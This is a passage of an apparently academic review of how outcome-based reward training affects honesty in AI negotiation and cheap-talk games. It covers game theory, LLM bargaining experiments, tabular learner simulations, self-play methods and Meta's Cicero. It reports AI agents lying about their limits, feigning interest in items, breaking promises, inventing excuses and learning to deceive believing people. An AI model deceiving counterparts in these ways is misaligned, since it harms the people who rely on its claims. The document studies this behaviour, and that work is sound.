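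Deng and colleagues' models also traded more often than theory would suggest. They report a trade rate of about 92%, compared with a ceiling of about 74% from related theoretical models. (That ceiling must assume a less favourable spread of limits than the uniform one, which allows 84%.) They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the agents knew nothing about the range of their partner's limits and no existing theory fits that case. If the comparison is fair, the agents conceded more than self-interest required.

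### When talk before the offers is informative

A buyer wants the seller to think its limit is low, whatever the limit really is. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed that a seller can still have reason to believe some of what a buyer says about its limit. They added a round of cheap talk before the double auction, where each party says either that it is keen to trade or that it isn't.

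In this equilibrium, if the buyer and seller both say they are keen, they trade at a price of one half. If only one does, they go on to the auction, and the price tends to favour the one who sounded reluctant. If neither does, they give up, with the buyer bidding 0 and the seller asking 1. This is an equilibrium of the auction because neither side can gain by switching to a serious offer alone.

Sounding reluctant lowers the price a buyer pays but makes a trade less likely, and different buyers weigh these effects differently. Suppose a buyer who says "keen" has a 75% chance of trading at a price of 0.5, while one who says "not keen" has a 50% chance of trading at 0.4.

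| Buyer's limit | Average gain from "keen" | Average gain from "not keen" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.10 |

The buyer with the high limit has more to lose if talks collapse, so it admits that it is keen, while the buyer with the low limit truthfully says that it isn't. Their claims are informative even though neither buyer minds lying.

Chicago Policy Review's *Cheap Talk and the Economics of Negotiation* describes what may be the same tradeoff in a large online marketplace. Sellers who listed items at multiples of $100 received much lower first offers than sellers who chose more precise prices nearby. Even experienced sellers use round prices, though a seller would seem better off asking $198 than $200. The cheap-talk explanation is that sellers use round prices to signal that they will take less in return for a quicker sale.

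In the uniform case, talk can't raise the total gains above 84% of the possible gains, because that limit applies to every voluntary, self-financing scheme, including talk followed by an auction. Talk also stays informative only while buyers who say they are reluctant risk losing the deal. If a frozen partner never walks away and always gives reluctant buyers a better price, "not keen" is the best message for every buyer, and an agent trained on outcome rewards would learn to say it every time.

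### Bargaining over several issues

When a buyer and seller negotiate only over price, whatever one side gains, the other loses. If they also have to agree on delivery and a warranty, honesty can increase their total gain. Suppose fast delivery is worth 8 to the buyer and costs the seller 2, while the warranty is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the seller 8. Fast delivery alone creates a total gain of 6, both together create no gain, and the warranty alone creates a loss of 6. If they tell each other what matters to them, they can find the best package. But a seller who learns how much the buyer wants fast delivery can charge nearly 8 for it, so the buyer has a reason not to reveal this.

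An agent can gain by feigning interest in an item it doesn't want, then conceding that item in exchange for something it does want. Suppose an agent and its partner are dividing two books and a hat. The books are worth 5 each to the agent and 3 each to the partner. The hat is worth 4 to the partner and nothing to the agent. If the agent admits this, the partner may take the hat and ask for a book as well, which leaves the agent with 5 and the partner with 7. If the agent instead pretends to value the hat highly, it can trade its claim to the hat for both books, which leaves the agent with 10 and the partner with 4.

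The false claim raised the total from 12 to 14 because the agent values the books more than the partner does. A high joint score is therefore not evidence that the parties were honest. The tactic is also risky, since the partner may offer the agent the hat and keep both books.

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues noticed this tactic in the agent described in the first section. They did not measure how much of the agent's score came from it.

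To use the tactic deliberately, an agent must turn what it knows about its partner into a better deal for itself. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that two large open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, did this badly. In their main experiment, a Qwen buyer and a Qwen seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The scores below run from 0, the point at which the agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

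| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Learning the buyer's priorities made the seller worse off. The seller usually identified them correctly in its private reasoning, but then gave the buyer what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. The final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about money.

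The buyer did better when the seller knew what the buyer wanted, but this may not be a case for openness, because the scores seem to cover only completed deals. If each failed negotiation counts as 0, the buyer's average hardly changes, from 0.57 to 0.56, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. When both knew each other's priorities, their combined average rose slightly even with failures counted as 0, from 0.95 to 0.99.

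Cosentino and colleagues also had agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%. The result suggests that a model may misstate its preferences and still gain little, because it handles the exchange that follows poorly, but the study did not measure lying.

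### Did the agents that lied more earn more?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested what happens when only one side's limit is secret. Each of five models bargained against itself over ten cheap goods, with 80 negotiations in each condition. In every round, both agents sent a message and an offer, and they struck a deal at the midpoint as soon as their offers crossed. GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, was the judge. It saw both limits and rated honesty from 0 (an outright lie about the limit) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). A score of 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone.

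Theory predicts that an agent gains when it knows both limits and its partner knows only one, but the better-informed agent did worse. The table shows each side's share of the available gain when both sides knew both limits and when only that side did.

| Model | Seller, both limits known | Seller, own limit secret | Buyer, both limits known | Buyer, own limit secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1% | 28.7% | 51.9% | 31.8% |
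| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 28.1% | 56.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 53.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.9% | 40.8% | 50.1% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6% | 41.7% | 56.1% | 34.5% |

The agents with a secret limit misled their partners, with average honesty scores between 1.01 and 1.26. The partners were slightly too trusting, yet the prices favored them. The paper's explanation that fits better is that the uninformed side opened with an extreme offer and the informed side moved towards it. The first price had a similar effect in the car negotiations. At one point the paper also attributes the uneven prices to dishonest agents taking advantage of credulous ones, but its own figures contradict that.

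These results show that these agents would have been better off if their partners had known their limits. They don't prove that lying lowered anyone's earnings, because no group of informed agents was instructed to be honest. The paper also plots each model's honesty against its average earnings. All five models earned about half of the gain, but this had to happen because each model played both sides and nearly every negotiation ended in a deal.

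*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because different models faced each other. Thirteen models negotiated in scenarios adapted from business-school courses, and a model counted their lies without knowing which agent was which. Across 3,270 deals over several issues, after adjusting for which models took part, an agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent got 3.2 percentage points more of the joint gain on average. One lie per message is a large gap, though, and a gap of one standard deviation (0.575 lies per message) went with an advantage of only 1.9 points.

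The judge also rated each agent's reputation based on its behavior in the conversation. Agents with better ratings than their opponents got less of the gain, by 1.8 points per standard deviation. In repeated dealings, a bad impression might lose an agent later deals, but a score based on one negotiation doesn't count those losses.

The link between lying and earnings is credible but weak, and it may not be causal. An agent that bargains hard may lie more and also get better terms for reasons other than the lies. The analysis left out failed negotiations, so it would miss any deals that fell through because of lies. It also left out negotiations over a single price, where many of the models lied more often. In that setting, o4-mini told 47 lies per 100 messages, compared with 6 when there were several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or rival quotes are harder to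 check when only the price is being negotiated.

Across models, there was no simple relationship between how often a model lied and how large a share it won. When the models haggled over a single price without extra planning tools, GPT-5 took the largest share, 63%, with 29 lies per 100 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 42% with 50 lies per 100 messages, and Grok 3 Mini took 45% with 12.

A further experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues is the most direct test of an outcome reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as either the buyer or the seller against a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model received its share of the gain as a reward, or zero if there was no deal. They used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, and normally replaced each reward with its rank among 16 attempts at the same negotiation.

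| Trained agent | Change in its average share of the gain | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Buyer, CISPO without ranking | +0.33 | −0.18 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Training for profit raised earnings and lowered honesty every time, as the argument from success rewards predicts. But larger losses of honesty did not always bring larger gains in earnings. Without ranking, the CISPO buyer lost half as much honesty as it did with ranking, and kept nearly nine tenths of the earnings gain. The seller whose honesty fell furthest gained the least, because it pushed for such high prices that its deal rate dropped by 28 percentage points. When it made a deal, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so on average the buyer would have been better off with no deal.

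Some of the fall in honesty scores may reflect more aggressive offers rather than more lies. In one example, the original model and a version trained against itself each sold salt with a seller's limit of $4.52 and a buyer's limit of $6.17. Both sellers opened with bland remarks about wanting a fair price. The original asked $5.50 and its negotiation got an honesty score of 2, while the trained version asked $7.00 and its negotiation got 0. The judge saw the offers as well as the messages, so it may have counted aggressive offers as dishonest. Scoring the messages without the offers would help show how much of the decline came from false claims.

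## What reward-driven learners do in cheap-talk games

In most of the training experiments so far, only one side learned. The Old Bailey prosecutor faced an unchanging juror, and the bargaining models faced a frozen copy of their starting point. In an equilibrium, by contrast, each party has fully adjusted to the other, but the concept doesn't explain how they got there. Garrido-Merchán lists impossibility theorems showing that parties who adjust using only their own payoffs aren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every game.

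Economists have studied this question in cheap-talk games mostly by simulation. Small programs play the shop assistant and customer game up to a hundred million times, learning only from their payoffs.

### How the programs learn

The two main studies use *tabular Q-learning*. The assistant's program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of customer need and message. Each entry estimates what that message earns for that need. After sending a message, the program moves the entry part of the way towards the reward it received:

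new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward − old estimate).

The learning rate *α* is a small number such as 0.1. To choose a message, the program uses a *softmax* rule, which makes the probability of each message proportional to

*e*^(estimate / *τ*),

where *τ*, the temperature, controls how much the program experiments. Suppose that two messages have estimates of −0.01 and −0.04. The program picks the better one 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and 95% of the time at 0.01. Researchers lower the temperature as training goes on, so the program experiments less and less.

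The messages mean nothing at the start. They gain meaning only if the assistant uses a message more often for some needs than for others and the customer responds to that difference.

### When both sides learn at the same speed

Condorelli and Furlan gave both parties such a table and the same learning rate. There were six possible needs (0, 0.2 and so on up to 1), and the customer chose among 11 laptops. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. The strategies stabilized in every run, usually within a million rounds. In most runs, neither program could then have gained by changing its strategy, and in the rest the possible gain was tiny.

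The indifference conditions from the third section give the best equilibrium for six needs. The last column shows how much of the benefit of full information the customer gets.

| Bias | Needs that share a message in the best equilibrium | Customer's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | None | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0 alone; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 86% |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 69% |
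| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 alone; 0.2 to 1 | 43% |
| Above 0.3 | All of them (babbling) | 0% |

The programs conveyed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they ended up in either the best or the second-best equilibrium. They tended to drop to the second best before the best disappeared. By then, an assistant whose customer is at the edge of a group is nearly indifferent between two messages, so the reward probably does little to maintain the finer grouping.

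At low biases, the learners conveyed less information than the best equilibrium allows. Full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, but they reached it only when the bias was almost zero. At 0.05, they were already using the three groups in the table's second row. People in Cai and Wang's laboratory tended to convey more than the best equilibrium allows, and Condorelli and Furlan concede that simple learners fit the human data poorly.

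In one of Condorelli and Furlan's variations, where low needs were more common than high ones, the assistant seemed to manipulate the customer successfully. The customer ended up worse off than if it had ignored every message, while the assistant did better than under babbling. This should not happen in equilibrium, because the customer could ignore the messages. They have no convincing explanation, but suspect it happens because the customer sometimes has several equally good purchases to choose from.

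### When the customer adapts at once

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, kept the learning assistant but gave it a fully rational customer. This customer always knows the assistant's current policy, and after each message buys an amount equal to the average need of the customers who would receive it. The customer can't tell whether a message is an experiment, and doesn't try to train the assistant. Their example is Airbnb, which suggests prices to many hosts, none of whom can influence its algorithm alone.

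In the first case, the assistant has no bias, so both parties want the same purchase. Babbling is still an equilibrium, but the assistant doesn't stay there. Suppose it happens to use one message slightly more often for a need of 0.9. The customer then buys slightly more after that message, which improves the result when the need is 0.9 and worsens it when the need is 0.1. The assistant therefore uses the message more for high needs and less for low ones, which makes the message even more informative.

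Calvano and colleagues proved that the program can settle only on an equilibrium that meets three conditions:

- needs that share a message are next to each other on the scale
- the middle need, 0.5, shares its message with no other need
- neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one

With 21 possible needs, the coarsest such arrangement has a separate message for 0.5 and for each of its two neighbours. The remaining needs on each side share messages in groups of two, three and four, moving outwards. Even this arrangement gives the customer 98% of the benefit of full information. In the simulations that started from babbling, the figure ranged from 98.0% to 99.5%.

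No run reached full honesty, even when the program started there, because the program experiments with random messages. If 20% of the uses of the message for 0.1 are random, a customer who hears it expects a need of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. The message for 0.05 leads the customer to buy 0.14, which is closer to the 0.1 that both parties want. The program therefore learns to understate low needs and overstate high ones. Needs near the ends of the scale come to share messages, and can continue to do so after most of the experimentation has stopped. If people took these messages literally, the assistant would be making false statements even though it has no conflict of interest with the customer.

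### One turn of the cycle

Calvano and colleagues proved that the program can't settle on any equilibrium of the cheap-talk model once the assistant's bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring needs, which is 0.025 with 21 needs. When they simulated biases of 0.1 and 0.2, every run ended in a cycle.

High needs stay in one or more stable groups. Below them, nearly every need has its own message at any given moment, but the messages keep changing hands. With a bias of 0.1, a simplified turn of the cycle goes like this:

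1. When the customer needs 0.2, the assistant would like to sell 0.3. It discovers that the message for 0.3 achieves exactly that and starts using it.
2. The customer now gets this message for both needs and buys 0.25.
3. When the need is 0.3, the assistant wants to sell 0.4, so a purchase of 0.25 is worse than before. It switches to the message for 0.4.
4. The old message for 0.3 now comes only from assistants whose customers need 0.2, so the customer buys 0.2. The exaggeration has stopped working because the message has changed its meaning.
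5. The same thing happens all along the lower part of the scale. The assistant abandons the lowest message, which then appears only in random experiments. The customer learns nothing from it and buys 0.5.
6. When the customer needs 0.4, the assistant wants to sell 0.5, so it takes up the abandoned message. The customer works out that this message now means 0.4, and the exaggeration starts again.

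Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an "escalator". Under Sobel's definitions, the assistant is deceiving the customer at step 1, because its previous message would have revealed the need of 0.2. It isn't lying, because its messages have no accepted meaning.

On average, this deception earns the assistant nothing. As in the third section, exaggeration can't raise the customer's average purchase, and both parties lose when messages become less clear.

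Both also earn more in the cycle than in the best equilibrium, which would give the customer about 73% of the benefit of full information at a bias of 0.1. The assistant's slow learning probably explains the improvement. A fully rational assistant would exploit every precise message immediately, but the program takes time to find each exaggeration, and its messages stay fairly precise while it does. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a biased platform could do better by leaving its advice to such a program than by working out the best equilibrium itself.

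### Why one pair settles and the other doesn't

The threshold in Calvano and colleagues' theorem is a bias of 0.1 when there are six needs. The theorem therefore applies at biases where Condorelli and Furlan's programs converged, so the difference in results must come from how the parties learn.

One difference is that Condorelli and Furlan's customer learns from experience at the same rate as the assistant, while Calvano and colleagues' customer always knows the assistant's current policy. Condorelli and Furlan also let experimentation fade to zero, so the customer's response to an unused message can stay wherever it was when the experiments stopped. If no assistant would gain from that response, the equilibrium survives. Calvano and colleagues' program always chooses at least 0.1% of its messages at random, so the customer's response to an abandoned message always returns to a purchase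 near 0.5, and some assistant would always gain from that purchase.

Neither study changes only one of these features, so it is hard to say which matters more. Their findings on experimentation also have conflicting implications for a developer. More experimentation brought Condorelli and Furlan's pairs closer to the best equilibrium. In the other study, letting experimentation fade more slowly helped an unbiased assistant reach full honesty but reduced a biased assistant's payoff.

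The table shows what is known about the customer's speed when the assistant has a moderate bias.

| How quickly the customer adapts | What the assistant learns | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The best response to fixed reactions | Theory and training experiments |
| More slowly than the assistant | Possibly more extreme claims, or babbling | Untested conjecture |
| At the same speed | An equilibrium, often the best or second best | Simulations |
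| Faster, or at once | A cycle that conveys more than any equilibrium | Proof that it can't settle; simulations of the cycle |

The theorem also covers a customer who learns from experience, provided the customer learns much faster than the assistant. For a customer who lags behind, Calvano and colleagues only conjecture that the assistant would adjust to reactions the customer had already abandoned, so it might overcorrect and make increasingly extreme claims. The cycle could then widen or collapse into babbling. They did not simulate this case, although it may be the closest to a model whose training partner is updated only occasionally.

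A lag in the buyer's response matters even more with the laptop seller, who wants a sale whatever the facts. Suppose the seller starts out honest and the buyer always knows its policy. The seller learns that it can sell faulty laptops by calling them "sound", and does so more often, until it describes more than 3/7 of the faulty ones that way. The buyer then refuses every laptop and, as the section on reputation explained, nothing in training restores the seller's honesty. If the buyer instead reconsiders only after every 100 laptops, a seller that has learned to say "sound" every time sells about 70 faulty ones before the buyer reacts.

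### Neural agents that invented their own symbols

Computer scientists had trained neural networks to communicate before either of these studies, mostly in games where both sides wanted the same thing. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) adapted the task Lewis and colleagues had used to study a game with conflict. Two agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, which each agent valued differently. They could exchange proposals, which were binding if accepted, or strings of symbols with no prior meaning, or both.

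Agents rewarded only for their own share made no use of the symbols. With symbols alone, they achieved 75% of the highest possible joint score, compared with 77% when they couldn't communicate. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. A classifier trained to recover the agents' hidden values from the messages was right 21% of the time for one agent and 25% for the other, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

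The symbols did help agents rewarded for the joint score, who reached 99% with them and 95% without. One agent in each pair became the speaker, and the classifier recovered its values 81% of the time. Selfish agents could still bargain by exchanging binding proposals, and they reached 87% with both channels.

Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, and suspected that the lack of repeated interaction was part of the reason for their result. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) described the result as confirming Crawford and Sobel's theory. That is too strong, because the theory rules out informative messages only when the conflict of interest is large enough.

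*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) showed that neural agents can learn to communicate using standard learning methods when their interests partly conflict. The agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more. Their game used positions on a circle. Condorelli and Furlan point out that nobody has worked out the equilibria of this game, so we can't tell whether the agents communicated as much as theory allows.

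### From invented symbols to ordinary words

*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) explains that agents in this line of research start with random parameters and no vocabulary. Their symbols have no meaning at first, so a selfish agent has no trust to exploit. A language model starts with words that its partner already understands, which changes what an outcome reward can teach it.

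Cao and colleagues' agents learned to repeat one symbol, while the agent that Lewis and colleagues trained on human dialogue learned to feign interest in items it didn't want. The tasks were nearly the same, but Lewis's agent shared a language with its partner and the partner's weights were frozen, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made the tactic possible.

Existing meanings could also stop the escalation. If the customer still took the lowest word as a sign of the lowest need, that word would not become a way to sell 0.5 after it was abandoned. Gordon and colleagues' learning process, described in the third section, relies on this kind of shared ordering and settles on the most informative equilibrium.

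Calvano and colleagues also tried giving the words natural meanings, either by adding a small penalty for departing from those meanings or by assuming that some customers take the words literally. They report that similar patterns reappeared and that the programs came to use the words in their natural senses. However, they give no figures for these runs, and it is unclear how a message could keep its natural meaning throughout the full cycle.

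Other differences make it risky to apply these results to language models. A tabular program learns about each message and each need separately, so when one exaggeration works, it learns nothing about the others. A language model may generalise from one successful lie to many situations, and could find new exaggerations faster than its partner can learn to discount them.

The simulations also describe behaviour after at least hundreds of thousands of rounds, whereas the Old Bailey prosecutor was fabricating evidence in most trials after 100 training steps. A model's developers may stop training long before it reaches an equilibrium or a stable cycle, and what it has learned by then depends heavily on how its partner responded at the start. Condorelli and Furlan leave open whether natural language would make such learners more informative, and whether people would be easier for them to deceive.

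## Self-play and population training

*Self-play* trains an agent against copies or past versions of itself, so its partner improves as it does. If the game has two roles, such as seller and buyer, the developer trains a policy for each and lets the two improve against each other. Unlike a frozen partner, a buyer that keeps learning will stop believing lies, but the seller can still come out of this training as dishonest as one trained against a buyer that believed everything.

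### Exploitability, fictitious play and response oracles

Reward is a poor measure of progress in self-play, since a seller's earnings may fall because it got worse or because the buyer got better. Researchers instead measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium by adding up how much each player could gain if it switched to its best response while the other player kept its policy. In two-player games, this total is usually called *exploitability*, and it is zero only in equilibrium.

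An honest laptop seller facing a believing buyer could raise its average reward from 0.3 to 1 by lying, and the buyer could not raise its own, so the pair's exploitability is 0.7. If the seller always says "sound" and the buyer refuses to buy, exploitability is zero. Because exploitability measures stability rather than honesty or welfare, it ranks a pair that never trades above a pair in which both sides gain.

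The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is *iterated best response*, in which each player in turn learns the best reply to the other's latest policy. The policies can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors.

In *fictitious play* (1951), each player responds to the average of the other's past policies. If the opponent has used rock, paper and scissors equally often, the player then has no recent habit to exploit. *XDO* (2021) describes a version with neural networks, in which one network is trained by reinforcement learning to respond to this average and a second learns to imitate the average of past responses.

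Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined these ideas in a method called *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO:

1. Start with one or more policies for each player.
2. Play every combination of them and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of each player's policies.
4. For each player, freeze the others at their mixtures and train a new policy to do as well as possible against them.
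5. Add the new policies to the collection and return to step 2.

Each round is thus an ordinary frozen-partner problem, but the frozen partner changes between rounds. The mixture chosen in step 3 determines the kind of training. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives iterated best response, and weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play. Using an equilibrium of the table gives an older method called *double oracle*.

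### What is guaranteed, and for whom

The guarantees are strongest in two-player *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Fictitious play converges to equilibrium in these games. Each game also has a single value, which *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines as the payoff the first player can secure no matter what the other does.

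In the poker example, a bettor who has the winning hand a quarter of the time and bluffs with one sixth of the losing hands averages 0.375 per hand, whether the opponent folds to every bet or calls every bet. Self-play that reached this equilibrium would produce a bettor that nobody could beat but that still bluffed.

In a zero-sum game, cheap talk earns neither side more than silence would. Babbling, where messages carry no information and are ignored, is always an equilibrium, and all equilibria have the same value.

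The laptop sale isn't zero-sum, because both parties gain when a sound laptop is sold. In games like this, different equilibria can have different payoffs, as the babbling and two-message equilibria do for the shop assistant. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO that targets equilibria will still reach one in a finite game if it runs for long enough and always has some chance of finding a profitable change. But it may reach a bad one. Lanctot and colleagues warn that the policies can become fitted to one equilibrium and do poorly with partners who are used to another.

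"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" reports an experiment on pairs of agents that learned side by side, each treating the other as part of its environment. The experiment trained pairs several times from different random starting points, then swapped partners between runs. In a game of laser tag, the swap lowered average scores by 34% to 72%, depending on the map. A faster approximation to policy-space response oracles (PSRO) cut the loss to between 6% and 15%. Two other games showed almost no loss, presumably because they required little coordination. A person who talks to a trained agent is likewise a partner it did not train with.

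In large games, researchers can't compute exact best responses, so the exploitability they measure is a lower bound. A low estimate may mean that no lie would increase reward, or that training failed to find one that would.

### The laptop seller after self-play

Suppose the seller starts out honest, the buyer believes every claim, and the two take turns learning a best response.

| Stage | Seller | Buyer | Seller's average | Buyer's average | Exploitability |
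|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Honest | Believes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Seller learns | Always "sound" | Believes | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Buyer learns | Always "sound" | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seller no longer gains from lying, but, as in the section on reputation, nothing pushes it back towards honesty. If it drifted back to honesty, the buyer's best response would be to believe it, and lying would become profitable again.

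Fictitious play breaks this tie in favour of lying. Let both players respond in each round to the average of the other's earlier policies:

- In round 2, the buyer has seen only honesty and still believes. The seller has seen only belief and always says "sound".
- In round 3, the average seller has called half of the faulty laptops "sound". This is more than 3/7, the most a buyer can tolerate, so the buyer refuses, and it goes on refusing in every later round.
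- The seller keeps lying, because the average of past buyers always includes the two rounds in which the buyer believed.

After 100 rounds, the average buyer accepts "sound" 2% of the time. Against that average, a seller who always says "sound" earns 0.02 per laptop, while an honest seller earns 0.006. Remembering past partners makes training more stable, but here it also keeps lying more profitable than honesty.

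Double oracle allows a wider range of seller policies. It starts with the honest seller and the believing buyer, adds the constant liar, then adds the buyer who refuses, and stops. In every equilibrium of the resulting payoff table, the buyer refuses and the seller calls at least 3/7 of the faulty laptops "sound". The seller earns nothing whether it lies about 3/7 of them or all of them, so the reward does not favor either policy.

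The choice matters as soon as the seller meets a person who believes it:

| Faulty laptops the seller calls "sound" | Sales to the trained buyer | Sales to a believing person | The person's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0% | 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 0% | 79% | −0.19 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | −0.40 |

In the last row, the seller's claim deceived nobody at the end of training because the buyer had stopped believing it, so the seller lost its sales. The person does believe the claim, so the seller now deceives them and sells them faulty laptops without any change to its policy.

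Self-play against a varied population could also teach a seller to recognise buyers who believe it. In a small version of poker, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and their faster approximation of it with neural fictitious self-play. Neural fictitious self-play eventually reached lower exploitability, but the other two methods won more from a set of fixed opponents. The researchers suggest that the policies from these two methods had learned to spot and exploit weaker players' flaws. A seller trained with buyers who believe it and buyers who don't might likewise learn to tell them apart and lie only to the first group, though the poker agents exchanged no messages.

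### When imitation spreads a lie

Evolutionary models replace training with imitation, so higher-earning strategies spread through a population. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) simulates a game in which a sender sees the roll of a die and tells a receiver a number. The receiver then guesses the roll. A receiver who disbelieves the sender picks one of the other five numbers at random.

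Suppose the sender gains and the receiver loses when the guess is wrong. If a share *n* of receivers disbelieve, the truth leads to a wrong guess with probability *n*, and a lie does so with probability

(1 − *n*) + 0.8*n*.

The two are equal when *n* is 5/6. The same calculation for the receiver shows that senders must lie 5/6 of the time. At that rate, the number the sender names is correct one time in six, as often as any other number. The equilibrium is therefore babbling, and the 83% lying rate does not show that deception succeeds.

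Capraro and colleagues simulated a population of 500 players who took both roles and tended to copy players with higher payoffs. Most senders came to lie and most receivers came to disbelieve them, but the rates did not match the equilibrium. In one series of simulations, the share of players who both lied and disbelieved started at about 90% and approached 100% as the gain from a successful lie grew. (If everyone lies, messages regain a little value, because a receiver can rule out the number named and has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly.)

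When a wrong guess hurt both players, honesty and belief took over instead. Lying and disbelieving is also an equilibrium of that game, but imitation did not lead players to it. The model therefore supports the premise that deception depends on a conflict of interest. Its players meet at random and have no reputations, so it applies less well to markets where buyers can remember who lied.

### Negotiators that learned to give way

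*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined the training method that Lewis and colleagues had used for dividing books, hats and balls. The paper calls this self-play, but the partner was a fixed copy of a model that imitated people. About 80% of the human negotiations that model learned from ended in agreement, so the copy accepted almost any deal. In one example, it took a deal worth nothing to itself and 8 points out of 10 to the other agent.

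An agent trained against this partner never learned to compromise. When two copies of the trained agent negotiated with each other, they averaged 1.07 points each, which implies that they reached a deal in only about one negotiation in six.

Chawla and colleagues then trained agents against tougher partners, which were also frozen. They used three partners (the imitator, a selfish agent and a fair agent) and two rewards. The selfish reward was the agent's own score, and the fair reward subtracted three quarters of any gap between the two scores. A conversation that reached 20 messages without a deal earned both sides nothing. About 100 people negotiated with each of the six resulting agents. These are the results for the agents with the selfish reward:

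| Partner in training | Agent's average points | Person's average points | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of people | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% |
| Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% |
| Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% |

The agent trained against a selfish partner conceded more because refusing to concede had often left it with a score of zero. People who negotiated with it did as well as those who negotiated with the fair agents. The agents' scores did not differ significantly, so the clearest benefit was to the people.

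In effect, this agent had gone through one more step of iterated best response. That step ended trade in the laptop example, because nothing the seller says can persuade a buyer who has learned to ignore the seller's claims. It helped people here because a stubborn negotiator still accepts a good enough offer, so the agent can earn more by making one.

Chawla and colleagues also tried training one agent against a variety of partners, but training became unstable. They measured points and failed negotiations but not false statements, so the more generous agent may still have pretended to want items it didn't.

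### Cicero's promises

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Nothing enforces their promises. Meta's program Cicero, published in 2022, used self-play to improve its choice of moves while keeping them close to human play, and wrote its messages with a language model trained on human games. Its developers trained it to send messages that matched the moves it planned, and called it "largely honest and helpful".

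In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues checked that claim against transcripts of Cicero's games. They argue that a commitment is honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it, and they found cases where Cicero failed each test. After a fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it also lied to another player, explaining its absence by mentioning a girlfriend.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, gives a more favourable account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). He says that Cicero generally did not lie about its moves, for a good strategic reason. But it sometimes withheld messages or left out information when an honest answer would have put it at a disadvantage.

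These accounts can be reconciled. A program can send a message that matches its current plan, then find a better plan a turn later and break its word. Matching messages to moves also doesn't prevent silence, or lies that involve no move, such as one about a girlfriend. "Largely honest" may be a fair description of what Cicero said about its immediate plans, but it is too generous for how Cicero treated its allies.

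Cicero is weaker evidence that outcome rewards produce lies. Its language model learned by imitating people, not from a reward for winning, so the girlfriend it invented probably reflects what people write in online games. Deception does not seem to explain Cicero's success either. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), it won 20 of 24 games against people, who could often tell which player was the program. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites research that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, not better communication.

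### A competition with a judge that never learns

The bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues could not show that deception is evolutionarily stable because the client, played by GPT-4o, was never updated and had the same instructions in every session.

In one scenario, a client needs a website within 14 days, and a junior developer who needs at least 21 days is bidding for the job. A real client who believed a false promise would find out on day 15. The experiment left this out because the session ended when the client chose a winner.

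The bidders barely evolved either, since only one of the two revised its instructions, in a single best-response step against a frozen judge. After the revision, all six models made false claims in a larger share of their turns, whether or not their instructions had permitted deception. GPT-5's share rose from 64% to 78% when its instructions did not mention deception. At least 84% of sessions had already contained a falsehood before the revision, so the revision did not create the deception.

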